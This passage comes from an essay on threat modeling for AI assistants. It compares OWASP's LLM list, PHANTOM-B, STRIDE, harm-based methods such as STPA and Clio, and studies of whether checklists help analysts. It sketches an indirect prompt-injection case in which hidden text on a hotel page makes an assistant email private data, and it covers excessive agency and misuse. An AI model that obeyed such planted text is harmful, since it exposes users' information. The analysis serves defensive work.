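These are real threats, but most of the new meanings are narrower than the old ones. The stolen booking confirmation is a case of information disclosure, but the new meaning misses it because the confirmation was never in the training data. A team that replaced STRIDE with the new table would miss threats it used to find, so the table is better used as an addition to STRIDE. The paper's one trial measured whether fixes made a chatbot harder to attack, not whether the new meanings help people find threats.

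Both extensions also deal almost entirely with attacks. The best argument for AI-specific lists rests on failures without an attacker, such as the wrong dose and the rent rise. PHANTOM-B and the OWASP list are more useful for those.

### Causes, failures and consequences on one list

Critics can fairly complain that these lists mix different kinds of entries. The hotel attack fits at least three entries on OWASP's 2026 list. Prompt injection is how it starts, excessive agency is the design flaw that lets it do damage, and sensitive information disclosure is the result. Misinformation is a failure with its own causes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* mentions hallucinations and biased data among them, and PHANTOM-B has separate prompts for both.

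OWASP has tried to distinguish between similar entries. Respan explains that misinformation covers wrong output, improper output handling covers unsafe use of output, and checks on what goes into the model fall under prompt injection. These distinctions help, but the hotel attack still involves three entries in sequence, so one careful analyst could count it once and another could count it three times.

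Overlap between entries can help a team find threats, since a team that misses the hotel attack under prompt injection may catch it under excessive agency, but it makes threats harder to count. Shostack answers the objection by saying that PHANTOM-B consists of "prompts, rather than categories", so an analyst should move from the general threat to specific ones and not worry if a specific threat fits no single heading. That is a good answer for lists used only as prompts, but people also use them to classify threats. Customers put OWASP's entry numbers in security questionnaires, and testing firms attach them to their findings.

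Shostack criticizes OWASP's 2025 list because two of its entries, sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, are in his view special cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. OWASP has since widened the leakage entry into hidden context exposure. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports the argument for keeping it separate, that such a leak makes other attacks easier. For instance, an attacker who has seen the descriptions of the example assistant's tools knows what to make it do. But many leaks in ordinary software also make other attacks easier. A stronger reason to keep the entry is its practical advice, which is to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden text and to keep secrets out of it.

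Anthropomorphization raises a different difficulty because it describes how the team thinks rather than an event. Incident reports will not record it, so an assessor measuring a team's precision would not know whether to count it as a correct threat. The argument for listing it is that a mistake in the designers' thinking is easiest to fix before it reaches the design. The designers who trusted a stern instruction to stop the hotel attack made this mistake, and they would not have found it in a list of events. The term can also be confusing, because Auth0 uses anthropomorphism, under human-agent trust exploitation, for a weakness in users that someone exploits. Two teams may therefore write down the same term and mean different problems.

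OWASP moved in the opposite direction in 2025 when it replaced Overreliance with Misinformation, shifting the focus from the user's behaviour to the model's output. Wrong output is easier to record than user behaviour, but a company that rents its model has limited control over how often the output is wrong. It has much more control over whether anything checks a dose before the user sees it. The 2026 definition restores some of the focus on the user by requiring that the output be credible enough to influence a decision or an action.

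Calling agency "excessive" also requires a judgement about how much is enough. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, doubts that the entry deserves its high rank. In comments reported by ReversingLabs, he argues that a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough agency to do so. Similarly, an assistant that people want because it answers their mail needs enough agency to send replies. The entry prompts a team to ask how much agency its assistant should have, and the team has to answer based on what the product is for.

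### Lists that change

Only the top two entries kept their rank between the 2025 and 2026 editions. In a report from 2025, LLM06 means excessive agency, but the same label now means unbounded consumption, so Respan advises teams to record the edition with every entry number. Two entries from 2023 no longer have their own headings. Model theft is now part of unbounded consumption, and insecure plugin design is split between excessive agency and supply chain.

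OWASP has given reasons for changing its list. When it announced the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) said that practitioners had asked for guidance on retrieval, and that incidents had shown developers could not rely on system prompts staying secret. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says that AI is moving from models that generate content to agents that act. For the 2026 edition, the project widened existing categories and avoided adding new ones, because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list. For example, it put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection.

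Changes to the order of the ten entries matter little to a team that goes through all of them, but they matter more to a team that runs out of time after the first three. In 2025, such a team would not have reached excessive agency. PHANTOM-B may not last either, since Shostack says it reflects how people design and deploy these systems in 2026. STRIDE's headings have needed no such revision, partly because they are so abstract that they leave most of the work to the analyst.

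The two camps agree more about remedies than their lists suggest. The 2026 OWASP list, as Invicti quotes it, tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Advocates of containment give much the same advice.

If a user asks an assistant to write a letter to defraud a neighbour, containment does not protect the neighbour. If the model refuses and the user then tricks it into complying, an analyst can call that prompt injection. If the model writes the letter without being tricked, no entry in PHANTOM-B or the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications clearly applies, because the output is what the user asked for, the assistant has used no power beyond writing, and the neighbour is not on the diagram.

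## The case for starting from harms and observed use

The neighbour is missing because a data-flow diagram includes only the people and systems that exchange data with the product. Some people take this as a sign that teams start in the wrong place. They think a list of threats keeps attention on attacks that have already been described. They would have teams start with the people the product could affect, the losses those people could suffer, or how the product is used after release, and only then ask which part of the system is responsible.

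### Personas and cards

Persona non Grata is a method from DePaul University in which the team invents a person who would abuse the system. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (2018), the team first writes down the attacker's motivations and abilities, then moves on to targets and likely methods of attack.

For the example assistant, the persona might be somebody in debt who writes poorly, has no technical skill, and knows that a neighbour is waiting for a tax refund. The target is the neighbour's savings, and the likely method is to ask the assistant for a letter in the style of the tax office. The team has identified the fraudulent letter as a threat without considering access controls.

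Attacker personas depend on the team's ideas about who misbehaves. *Here's Johnny* (Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues, 2011) warned that assumptions about attackers are often limited or stereotypical. A team that pictures a skilled hacker is unlikely to consider someone who misuses the assistant because they are in debt. Attacker personas also miss accidental harms, such as a wrong medication dose, because nobody intends them.

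Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013), in *The Security Cards*, cast the net wider with a deck of 42 cards in four groups.

| Group | Cards | Question | What one card might suggest for the example assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human impact | 9 | What could people lose? | Physical wellbeing: the double dose |
| Adversary's motivations | 13 | Who might attack, and why? | Money: the letter to the neighbour |
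| Adversary's resources | 11 | What can the attacker draw on? | Inside knowledge: a former partner who knows the user's habits |
| Adversary's methods | 9 | How might the attack work? | Indirect attack: the hotel page |

The University of Washington's *Threat Surfacing Activity* (2013) explains how to run a session. Someone describes the system without analysing its security. Groups of three or four people read at least one card of each kind, then sort the cards by relevance to the system.

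One card in the University of Washington's *Human Impact* (2013) set covers how a system might directly or indirectly affect people's emotional or mental wellbeing. It could lead a team to consider a lonely user who talks to the assistant every night and stops calling friends, a harm that needs no attacker. But the full deck is designed for security. Three of its four groups, or 33 of the 42 cards, describe an adversary, and the summary question about human impact begins "If your system is compromised". A team worried about user harm would do better to use only the nine human-impact cards.

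*Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) reports that personas produce few false positives and consistent results but find only some types of threat. The cards help people find almost every type, but with many false positives. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon combined the two methods, using cards to generate ideas and then discarding personas with no realistic way to attack. The combined method was meant to produce no false positives and overlook no threats, but the survey records it as tried on only one scenario, which is little evidence that it can do both.

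### From use to stakeholder to harm

Cards leave the team to imagine how people will use the product. This was the most common difficulty among people who tried Farsight, a tool that Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built to help with it. Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes and tests prompts for a new product. It first compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows the closest matches. A language model then proposes uses for the product, the people affected by each use (the stakeholders), and harms to each of them. It labels each use as intended, high-stakes or misuse. The developer can edit, delete or add to the suggestions at every step.

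A chain for the example assistant might start with a use the team hadn't planned for, such as a daughter using it to summarize her elderly father's mail. The father is then a stakeholder, even though he has never opened the product. The harm is that he misses an operation because the assistant's summary of a hospital letter left out a change of date.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people at Google. Each person listed possible harms of an email summariser unaided, worked on a second product with one of three aids, then listed harms of an article summariser unaided. One third used Farsight, one third used a lighter version without the full tree of uses, stakeholders and harms, and the rest used a document that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with a published taxonomy of harms.

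On the second unaided attempt, the Farsight group listed 2.4 more harms on average than on the first, and the group with the lighter version listed 3.0 more. The group with the document showed almost no change. All three tools also changed how people approached the task, Farsight the most. Before using them, most people started from ways the model could fail, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from who would use the product and for what.

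Seven researchers rated the extra harms as no more likely or severe than the others, but their ratings are weak evidence either way because they agreed so little. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the severity of that harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. If experts disagree this much about how serious a harm is, a team can't easily use their ratings to decide which harms to work on first.

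Some participants had a more practical complaint, that Farsight showed them harms but not what to do about them. One said that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it on the wrong things. Engineers can usually act on a flaw. If the tool runner has permission to delete mail and doesn't need it, somebody can quickly remove the permission. Preventing a harm such as "the father misses his operation" could be the job of the people who chose the model, designed the summary screen or wrote the prompt, so it may be that none of them takes it on. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Farsight's chain to privacy and adds a step for planning remedies.

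### Losses, commands and causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better at connecting harms to components. It comes from safety engineering, where people use it on aircraft and other dangerous systems. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, treat safety as a matter of control, meaning that people can get hurt when a system gives the wrong command even though every part works as designed. The causes that Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists include human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements, none of which needs an attacker. The analysis has four steps:

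1. List the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each command and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Look for the reasons why the system might give an unsafe command, or fail to carry out a safe one.

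For the third step, the handbook lists four reasons a command can be unsafe: the system does not give it, the system gives it, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The last applies only to commands with a duration, such as braking.

For the example assistant's "send mail" command, the losses include money the user should not have to pay and private information that reaches the wrong person. The user controls the assistant through requests and approvals, the model decides when to send, the tool runner gives the command, and the mail service reports back. Sending an email has no duration, so the fourth possibility does not apply. Sending it twice counts as giving the command when it is unsafe, because the first copy has already gone, but it should have its own row.

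| How "send mail" goes wrong | Context | Loss | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent when needed | The user has until Friday to object to the rent rise | The user has to pay the higher rent | The objection is waiting for an approval request that the user never saw |
| Sent when harmful | The user said "deal with it" but has not decided to accept | The user has to pay the higher rent | Nobody specified when the assistant may commit the user to something |
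| Sent when harmful | The recipient has no right to the booking confirmation | Private information gets out | The model followed hidden text on the hotel page |
| Sent too early | The user is still waiting for advice from a tenants' association | The user loses the chance to negotiate | The model did not connect the two conversations |
| Sent too late | The objection goes out on Saturday | The user has to pay the higher rent | The tool runner queued the message and nobody set a deadline |
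| Repeated | An order for a spare part has gone, but no confirmation has come back | The user pays for two | The tool runner took silence for failure and tried again |

Only the hotel page involves an attacker. The analyst derives a requirement from each unsafe command by inverting it. For the last row, the tool runner must check whether a message has been sent before sending it again, which an engineer can build. The second row's requirement, that the assistant must not accept an obligation the user has not approved, is harder to build because something has to recognise when an email would commit the user to one.

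The first row shows a drawback of containment that a security analysis can easily miss. If the user must approve every email, an urgent one may never be sent. An analyst who looks only for actions to forbid will miss this harm because it comes from inaction.

STPA can also cover the wrong dose, even though the assistant only gives information. The user is the controller, the unsafe command is to take too much medicine, and the cause is false information from the assistant. Analysts will find the fraudulent letter only if they list the neighbour among the people who could lose something, so the method still depends on whom they think of at the start.

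Leveson and Thomas call their four possibilities "provably complete". The four may cover every way a command can be unsafe, but analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves.

### STPA on language-model products

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposed using the method for software built on language models, and several teams have since applied it. *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study* (2025) analyses a system that retrieves documents for a model to draw on. The hazards it lists include unacceptable output in response to a harmless prompt, poor output that nobody notices, and a user who relies on the system too much or too little. PHANTOM-B covers only relying too much, but a user who relies too little can also be harmed, for example by ignoring a correct warning about a medicine.

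*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and the assistant is supposed to read the calendar, move meetings and send emails.

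The method is to list the people involved and what each values, then turn the values into losses and the losses into requirements. The user values privacy, so emails must leave out private details unless the user explicitly allows them. The colleagues value timely news, so each change must trigger one email to each of them. Software outside the model then enforces these requirements as rules that can block an action, require it, allow it or make it depend on the user's confirmation. The rule that requires an email is the most interesting, since ordinary access controls limit what a program may do but don't require it to act.

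The researchers checked the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search for violations. The program soon found a leak when the rules were absent, but found none in the sequences it searched once they were added, and harmless sequences still worked. The result supports the design, but the researchers had not yet built the rules into a working agent, and the rules work only if something correctly labels the appointment as private. They also considered only agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise requirements for a general one. This excludes products like the example assistant, which reads mail, books hotels and discusses medicines.

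Labour is the other constraint. The tool runner in the example has at least five commands: search the mailbox, send mail, open a page, read from memory and write to memory. With three possibilities each, that makes 15 questions, far fewer than the 51 STRIDE pairs, but each question can have any number of contexts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the effort STPA takes, rather than its value, limits its use, and has a language model do much of the analysis. When the researchers analysed their own tool, one hazard they found was that a report could be emailed while it still contained known errors.

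### Watching what people do

The methods so far all require somebody to think of the harm. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, has a system called Clio that groups real conversations by similarity, so that analysts can find uses they did not know to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering set questions, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
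2. Software sorts the answers to one of these questions into clusters of similar conversations.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and gives it a title and a short description.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad topics down to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map and can colour them by other features, such as how often Claude refused.

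In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to repeat it.

The best evidence for this approach comes from abuse that no single conversation reveals. Clio revealed a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation, and removed it. A team that modelled threats one conversation at a time would have missed the operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, because it did not think it could anticipate every risk.

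Clio is much weaker on rare events, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random sample of 100,000. Even if it appears, one conversation is too few to form a cluster. To protect privacy, Clio's ordinary runs discard small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). Anthropic lifts that threshold for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, which improves detection but reduces users' privacy. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that people may stop asking assistants about sensitive matters if they fear their questions could appear in published summaries.

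The most common uses are not always the riskiest. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings for chatbot users, found that conversations about physical health made up less than 6% of the sample, but the system flagged 68.8% of the turns in those conversations. A team that reviewed uses in order of frequency would reach health late. However, most of those flags were for relying on health or legal advice, so the figure partly reflects what the designers chose to flag and does not show that the advice was bad.

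The most serious objection is that observation comes too late for some users. Analysts can find a cluster of conversations about double doses only after users have received the advice, and some will have followed it. Clio also covers only what people type, so a user who ended up in hospital may leave a similar log to one who ignored the advice. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tries to find failures earlier by simulating conversations based on real cases of suicide, psychosis and other crises, then clustering the harmful replies by kind of failure. This method doesn't require any new user to be hurt, but it still depends on harms that have already happened.

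### Categories all the same

All of these methods use categories. Personas are types of people, the human-impact cards are types of loss, and STPA has four types of control error. Even Clio's clusters depend on the questions that analysts choose. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used Clio to study 249,834 Claude conversations, with questions such as how critical the task was and how people engaged with the output. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the conversations that it found had broken its rules, fewer than 5% of the total. That is sensible for a study of collaboration, but a team looking for misuse could learn little from the results.

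These categories describe what happens to people, while those on a threat list describe how an attacker brings it about. The difference is useful because ways of hiding instructions from a reader will change, but an objection that arrives on Saturday will be too late whichever model wrote it. However, the category "sent when harmful" contains no information about hidden text, so a team that starts from harms can still use OWASP's lists or ATLAS to look for causes.

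## Whether checklists improve the threats people find

All three views rely on categories of some kind, so it matters whether lists help people find threats. Much of the careful research on this is about conventional software, such as a newspaper's publishing system and an airport control tower.

"Checklists work" can mean that a team with a checklist does better than a team without one, that one checklist does better than another, or that a checklist leads people to the threats that would do serious damage. Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to the others. Researchers have mostly compared one method with another, which doesn't show whether a team needs a checklist at all.

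### What trained teams find with STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues studied STRIDE at KU Leuven in Belgium. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a system that a newspaper publisher uses to produce digital editions, deliver them to subscribers and place advertisements. The main study covers the first two years, with 41 students in ten teams. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home. Projects like this one made up about half of their grade. The students were inexperienced, but they had more training than most people doing threat modeling at Microsoft, who had at most two hours according to Shostack.

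Each team drew a data-flow diagram, matched its elements to the STRIDE categories, and then worked through Microsoft's threat trees. A threat tree breaks down one STRIDE category, for one type of element, into increasingly specific threats, and the most specific are its leaves. Some of the twelve trees have many leaves (up to 20 for denial of service). Two security experts marked the teams' reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

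An average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. In the formulas for precision and recall, these averages give:

Precision = 21.1 / (21.1 + 4.9) = 21.1 / 26.0 = 0.81

Recall = 21.1 / (21.1 + 38.7) = 21.1 / 59.8 = 0.35

The published recall is 0.36 because the researchers averaged the recall of each of the ten teams. About four in five of the threats the teams reported were sound, but the teams missed nearly two thirds of the threats they could have found.

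Results varied widely between teams. The best team found 53 threats and missed two, a recall of 96%, though it also reported 15 incorrect threats, more than any other team. The worst found eight and missed 52, a recall of 13%. Only two of the ten teams found at least half of the threats, and the median recall was about 26%, well below the average. All the teams had the same lectures and trees, and neither the hours a team put in nor the size of its diagram predicted how many correct threats it found. These results weaken the hope that a taxonomy will make the outcome depend less on who does the analysis.

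Threat modeling was also slow. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 if the time includes drawing the diagram and writing up the threats. The diagrams had 14.3 elements on average, close to the fifteen in the example assistant. Applying every relevant leaf to every element would produce an average of 214 threats per diagram. The researchers estimate that doing this for the largest diagrams would take one analyst up to 26 working days, so it isn't surprising that every team used reduction.

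The students rated the method's first two steps as easy and the last two as of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. This is a danger with checklists, because people who reach the end of a list tend to feel that they have finished. Teams that had more difficulty identifying threats generally found more correct ones.

Teams did worse on some categories than others. For denial of service, they missed almost three threats for every one they found. For repudiation, they reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, mostly because their descriptions were vague or unrealistic. This weakness could be serious for an AI assistant, because repudiation is the category that leads a team to log who asked for what.

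In the third year, 16 students in four teams added logins and access rules to the publishing system before they analysed it. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, and productivity fell to 0.5 threats an hour. This was only a rough repeat of the first two years, because the diagrams were more than three times as large and only one expert marked the reports. Still, it suggests that the low recall in those years was not limited to a system without security.

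### Recall measured against STRIDE itself

The recall figures, including the 0.36, measure only how much of STRIDE's own list the students covered, which is a serious limitation for AI assistants. The researchers counted a threat as missed if a leaf of STRIDE's trees applied to the system and the team's report contained no example of it. A threat outside the trees, like the assistant's acceptance of the rent rise, could not count as missed, and reporting one would only lower a team's precision.

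An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a system faces 80 real threats, of which 60 are in the trees and 20 are not. A team that uses the trees finds 21 threats, all in the trees. A team with no list finds 25, of which 15 are in the trees.

| Team | Measured precision | Measured recall | Share of all real threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trees | 21/21 = 100% | 21/60 = 35% | 21/80 = 26% |
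| Without a list | 15/25 = 60% | 15/60 = 25% | 25/80 = 31% |

The team with the trees wins on both measures even though the other team found more real threats.

The scoring was also generous because the teams used reduction, so one example of a leaf was enough for the whole diagram. A team that mentioned eavesdropping on one data flow got credit for all of them. In the example assistant, a team could earn full credit for tampering with data flows without considering the one that carries the hotel page to the model.

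The study is still useful despite these problems. Researchers need a reference list from somewhere, and matching threats to leaves allowed two markers to agree almost every time. The low recall is also informative, because students who had the trees, ten days to work and a grade at stake still used only about a third of what applied. Publishing a longer list would probably not have helped them much.

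### With a list and without one

The Leuven study cannot show whether a checklist works better than no checklist, because every team used one. It does contain a hint, though, since the third-year teams wrote security requirements both before and after they used STRIDE.

Before the analysis, all four teams neglected authentication, although their instructions told them to cover it. They only assumed that some kind of login existed. Their access rules did not cover deleting information, and they had no fallback in case a rule failed. After the analysis, the teams also considered how customers could tell that they were dealing with the real system. They required login sessions to expire and passwords to be hard to guess, and they added second layers of protection. Some of the new requirements were too narrow, though, because they addressed data stores when the concern was the information in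 them.

The apparent improvement may be due to the extra time the teams had spent with the system by then, and Scandariato and colleagues describe these observations as preliminary.

The best test comes from air traffic control. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 15 professionals from several Italian air-traffic companies, who came for free training in security risk assessment. They analysed a remotely operated tower, where controllers follow traffic through cameras and other sensors instead of from the airport. Labunets's doctoral thesis gives the detailed results.

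Each participant worked alone for two days, using the same risk-assessment method. The researchers had already listed what needed protection, so participants only had to find threats and countermeasures. Five people had no catalogue, and the other ten each had one of two catalogues. The first, written for air traffic control, contained 32 threats in 155 pages. The second, a general catalogue from the German government's information-security office, contained 621 threats in about 2,500 pages.

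Independent security experts from the industry rated the results from 1 to 5. A set of threats scored 1 if the threats were unclear, 3 if some of them related to the control tower, and 5 if they were significant for it. The researchers chose not to count threats because anyone with a catalogue could copy out many irrelevant ones. Using expert ratings also avoids the circularity of the Leuven study, since a rater could give credit for a threat that was in neither catalogue.

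These were the average ratings for threats:

| Participants | With a catalogue | Without a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge | 4.12 (4 people) | 2.80 (5 people) |
| No security knowledge | 2.50 (6 people) | No such group |

Among people with security knowledge, those with a catalogue scored 1.32 points higher than those without one. If catalogues made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty (p = 0.02). Their countermeasures also scored higher, at 3.75 against 2.80 (p = 0.03). The effect is large, and of the studies described here, this one gives the strongest evidence that a list is better than no list.

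The finding also depends on only nine people, four of whom had a catalogue. There are 126 ways to place those four in a ranking of all nine from best to worst. Even if they had taken the top four places, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 2/126, or about 0.016, so the reported 0.02 implies that the two groups hardly overlapped. If one of the four had had a bad two days and come last, while the other three still took the top places, the p-value would have been 36/126, or about 0.29.

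The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers call the people in the top row "security experts", but the term covers anyone who reported experience in security or privacy. Only three of the 15 participants had any experience of risk assessment, and none had more than two years. If those three were mostly in the group of four, their experience could explain part of the gap.

I would most like to see a number in the empty cell of the table.

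The researchers wanted to know whether a catalogue can make up for a lack of security knowledge. They compared non-experts who had a catalogue with experts who had none. The direct test would have been to give a catalogue to half of a group of non-experts.

De Gramatica and colleagues reported in 2015 that the two groups found threats "of the same quality". The non-experts averaged 2.50 and the experts 2.80, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.50). But with groups of six and five people, only a very large difference would have been significant. Labunets also reports an equivalence test, which could not rule out a true difference of more than 0.7 points (p = 0.15). The experts may have been better, or the groups may have been equally good. By 2023, the researchers themselves called the comparison inconclusive and said it needed a bigger sample.

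The left-hand column of the table shows that, among people who had a catalogue, those with security knowledge scored 1.62 points higher than those without. That gap is larger than the 1.32 points between experts with a catalogue and experts without one. This suggests that a catalogue is more useful to people who already understand what its entries mean, though the study was not designed to test that.

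In discussions after the experiment, people with security knowledge said they would think for themselves first, then check the catalogue for anything they had forgotten. People without security knowledge wanted the catalogue as a starting point. One participant who had no catalogue watched neighbours struggle with one and said that they "kept on getting lost in the pages" and always came up with the same two or three items. The experiment did not compare the two orders, though thinking first and checking afterwards sounds sensible.

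Labunets also cites research on software requirements in which a catalogue and a systematic method worked significantly better together than either did alone. If the same is true of threats, giving engineers the OWASP list without showing them how to apply it to their diagram may achieve little.

### One list against another

The largest comparison of methods comes from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. More than 250 people took part, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another and applied it to a second system. The systems were an aircraft-maintenance application and one involving drones. The table combines the team numbers from the institute's slides with the findings in *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*.

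| Method | Teams | Types of threat found | False positives | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Depended on the team | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all, across all teams | Many | Low |
| Personas | 17 | Only some | Few | Highest |

The institute found that no method was clearly best. With STRIDE, the threats a team reported seemed to depend more on its members' backgrounds than on the method, which is consistent with the wide variation among the Leuven teams.

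The result for Security Cards is less impressive than it looks. "Almost all" describes the teams' combined findings, and no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. More teams also used the cards, which gave that method more chances to turn up a rare threat. If each team has a 10% chance of reporting a certain type of threat, whichever method it uses, the chance that at least one team reports it is 75% with 13 teams and 91% with 23.

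The false positives also need careful interpretation. The researchers compared the teams' threats with a set that professionals had identified, and Carnegie Mellon University concedes that threats outside the set may be "just unusual". For an AI assistant, those may be the threats the team needs to hear about. The Leuven study had the same circularity, but it used threat trees as the reference instead of professionals' findings.

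STRIDE may also have been at a disadvantage because the institute was interested in the early stages of development, and STRIDE is meant for a slightly later stage, when a team can draw a data-flow diagram. The teams used a lightweight variant from Ford.

Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, reports that the researchers then tried the institute's hybrid of cards and personas in a medium-sized project, where they adapted it to the project managers' interests. They could draw no general conclusions from the trial.

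Another idea from the institute, merging the work of many teams, may be more useful. The researchers tried it because no single team's threat model included every threat that the teams had identified. In one study, they combined the results of 108 students who had worked with personas in groups of three or four. If teams that use the same method find such different threats, asking a second team may well add more than giving the first team a second list, though the published results don't test that directly.

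*Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) compares a short catalogue specialised for air traffic with a long, general one. Eighteen master's students, working in pairs, used one or the other to analyse the remotely operated tower. Labunets gives average threat ratings of 3.33 for the specialised catalogue and 3.08 for the general one, with no significant difference. The 589 extra threats in the general catalogue brought no visible benefit. The students thought the specialised catalogue was more useful, but their results with it were not significantly better.

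Other comparisons are similarly inconclusive:

- Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre with 63 students, who found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are short accounts of how somebody could abuse a function. Nobody checked whether the threats were correct.
- They also describe a trial by Meland and colleagues in which seven professionals used two different libraries of reusable threat models. The libraries made no difference to the number or type of threats found.
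- In one of Labunets's experiments, students found more threats with a method based on diagrams than with one based on text. The advantage did not reappear in the next experiment.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction in a controlled experiment. The results can help a team choose between the two variants, but they cannot show whether STRIDE's six categories help, because every participant used them.

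Small studies like these can easily miss a moderate difference between lists, but they give a team little reason to spend months choosing one.

### The threats that matter

Precision and recall don't measure how severe a threat is, so a team could find 90% of its threats and still miss one that could ruin someone's life, without either measure showing it.

The Software Engineering Institute came closer than the Leuven study to measuring the importance of the threats found, because it checked how many of the professionals' threat types the other teams found. With some methods, no team found certain types. A team can't notice such a gap from its own results, since everybody who uses the same method may have it too.

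In the air-traffic experiment, one rater called the best set of threats excellent because it was the only one with a threat relating to air traffic itself, loss of separation (aircraft getting too close to each other). At least nine other people had a catalogue and two days to work but did not mention this threat, even though at least four of them had the catalogue written for air traffic control.

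Few things matter more in a control tower than preventing collisions, but the participants were looking for threats to an information system, and most of them apparently considered nothing else. This gives some support to the view that teams should start from harms. An analyst using STPA would have to list unacceptable losses first, and a collision would surely be near the top. But the evidence is one rater's remark about one experiment in which nobody used STPA.

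*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma and colleagues, 2021) compares the importance of the threats that car-industry experts found using STRIDE and a variant called eSTRIDE. Teams using STRIDE list threats first and rank them afterwards, while teams using eSTRIDE consider risk first and concentrate on the parts of the system where the most is at stake. Participants who used eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats, while those who used STRIDE found more medium- and low-priority ones. Overall productivity did not differ. The researchers accepted a small number of participants in exchange for realistic working sessions, so the doubling is only a promising sign.

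How a team describes its system also influences which threats it notices. Labunets summarises experiments by Stålhane and colleagues in which written accounts of how people use a system were better for finding threats related to user behaviour, while diagrams of messages between components were better for finding threats related to the system's internal workings. A data-flow diagram is much closer to these message diagrams, so a team that models an assistant only with a data-flow diagram may overlook threats related to user behaviour, whichever checklist it uses.

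None of these studies compared the threats people found with attacks or accidents that happened later. Their measures of importance all depend on somebody's judgement at the time.

### From students and older software to assistants

The most obvious objection to the Leuven study is that it used students, and this is partly fair. Tuma and colleagues put the precision of novices at 70% to 80% and that of security experts close to 100%, so professionals would probably report fewer incorrect threats than the students did. It is less clear that they would miss fewer threats. The professionals in the air-traffic experiment also varied widely, and six of the 15 produced poor results.

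Other findings are likely to carry over to AI assistants because they are about people. Engineers working on assistants will also skip parts of long lists, disagree with other teams and overestimate how thorough they were. ATLAS lists 178 techniques and sub-techniques, compared with the twelve trees the Leuven students had to deal with.

The figures transfer much less well to assistants. In Leuven, two experts could agree on which leaves applied to a publishing system because the failures of such systems were well understood. The failures of assistants are not as well understood. When seven researchers rated the severity of harms from AI products in the Farsight study, their agreement was barely better than chance. A reference list for an assistant would depend heavily on who drew it up, and so would any recall figure based on it.

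An assistant may also need repeated analysis, because the company behind it may replace the model several times a year. An average team in the main Leuven study spent 25 hours analyzing a design that stayed the same throughout. At one correct threat every 33 minutes, few teams will repeat the whole analysis each time the model changes.

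## Whether AI-specific methods find more

A method written for AI could be worth those hours if it leads analysts to threats that a general checklist misses. The obvious test would be to have some teams use STRIDE and others use an AI-specific method to analyse the same assistant. None of the studies below did quite that, and the closest compared two pieces of software.

### Three methods on one email system

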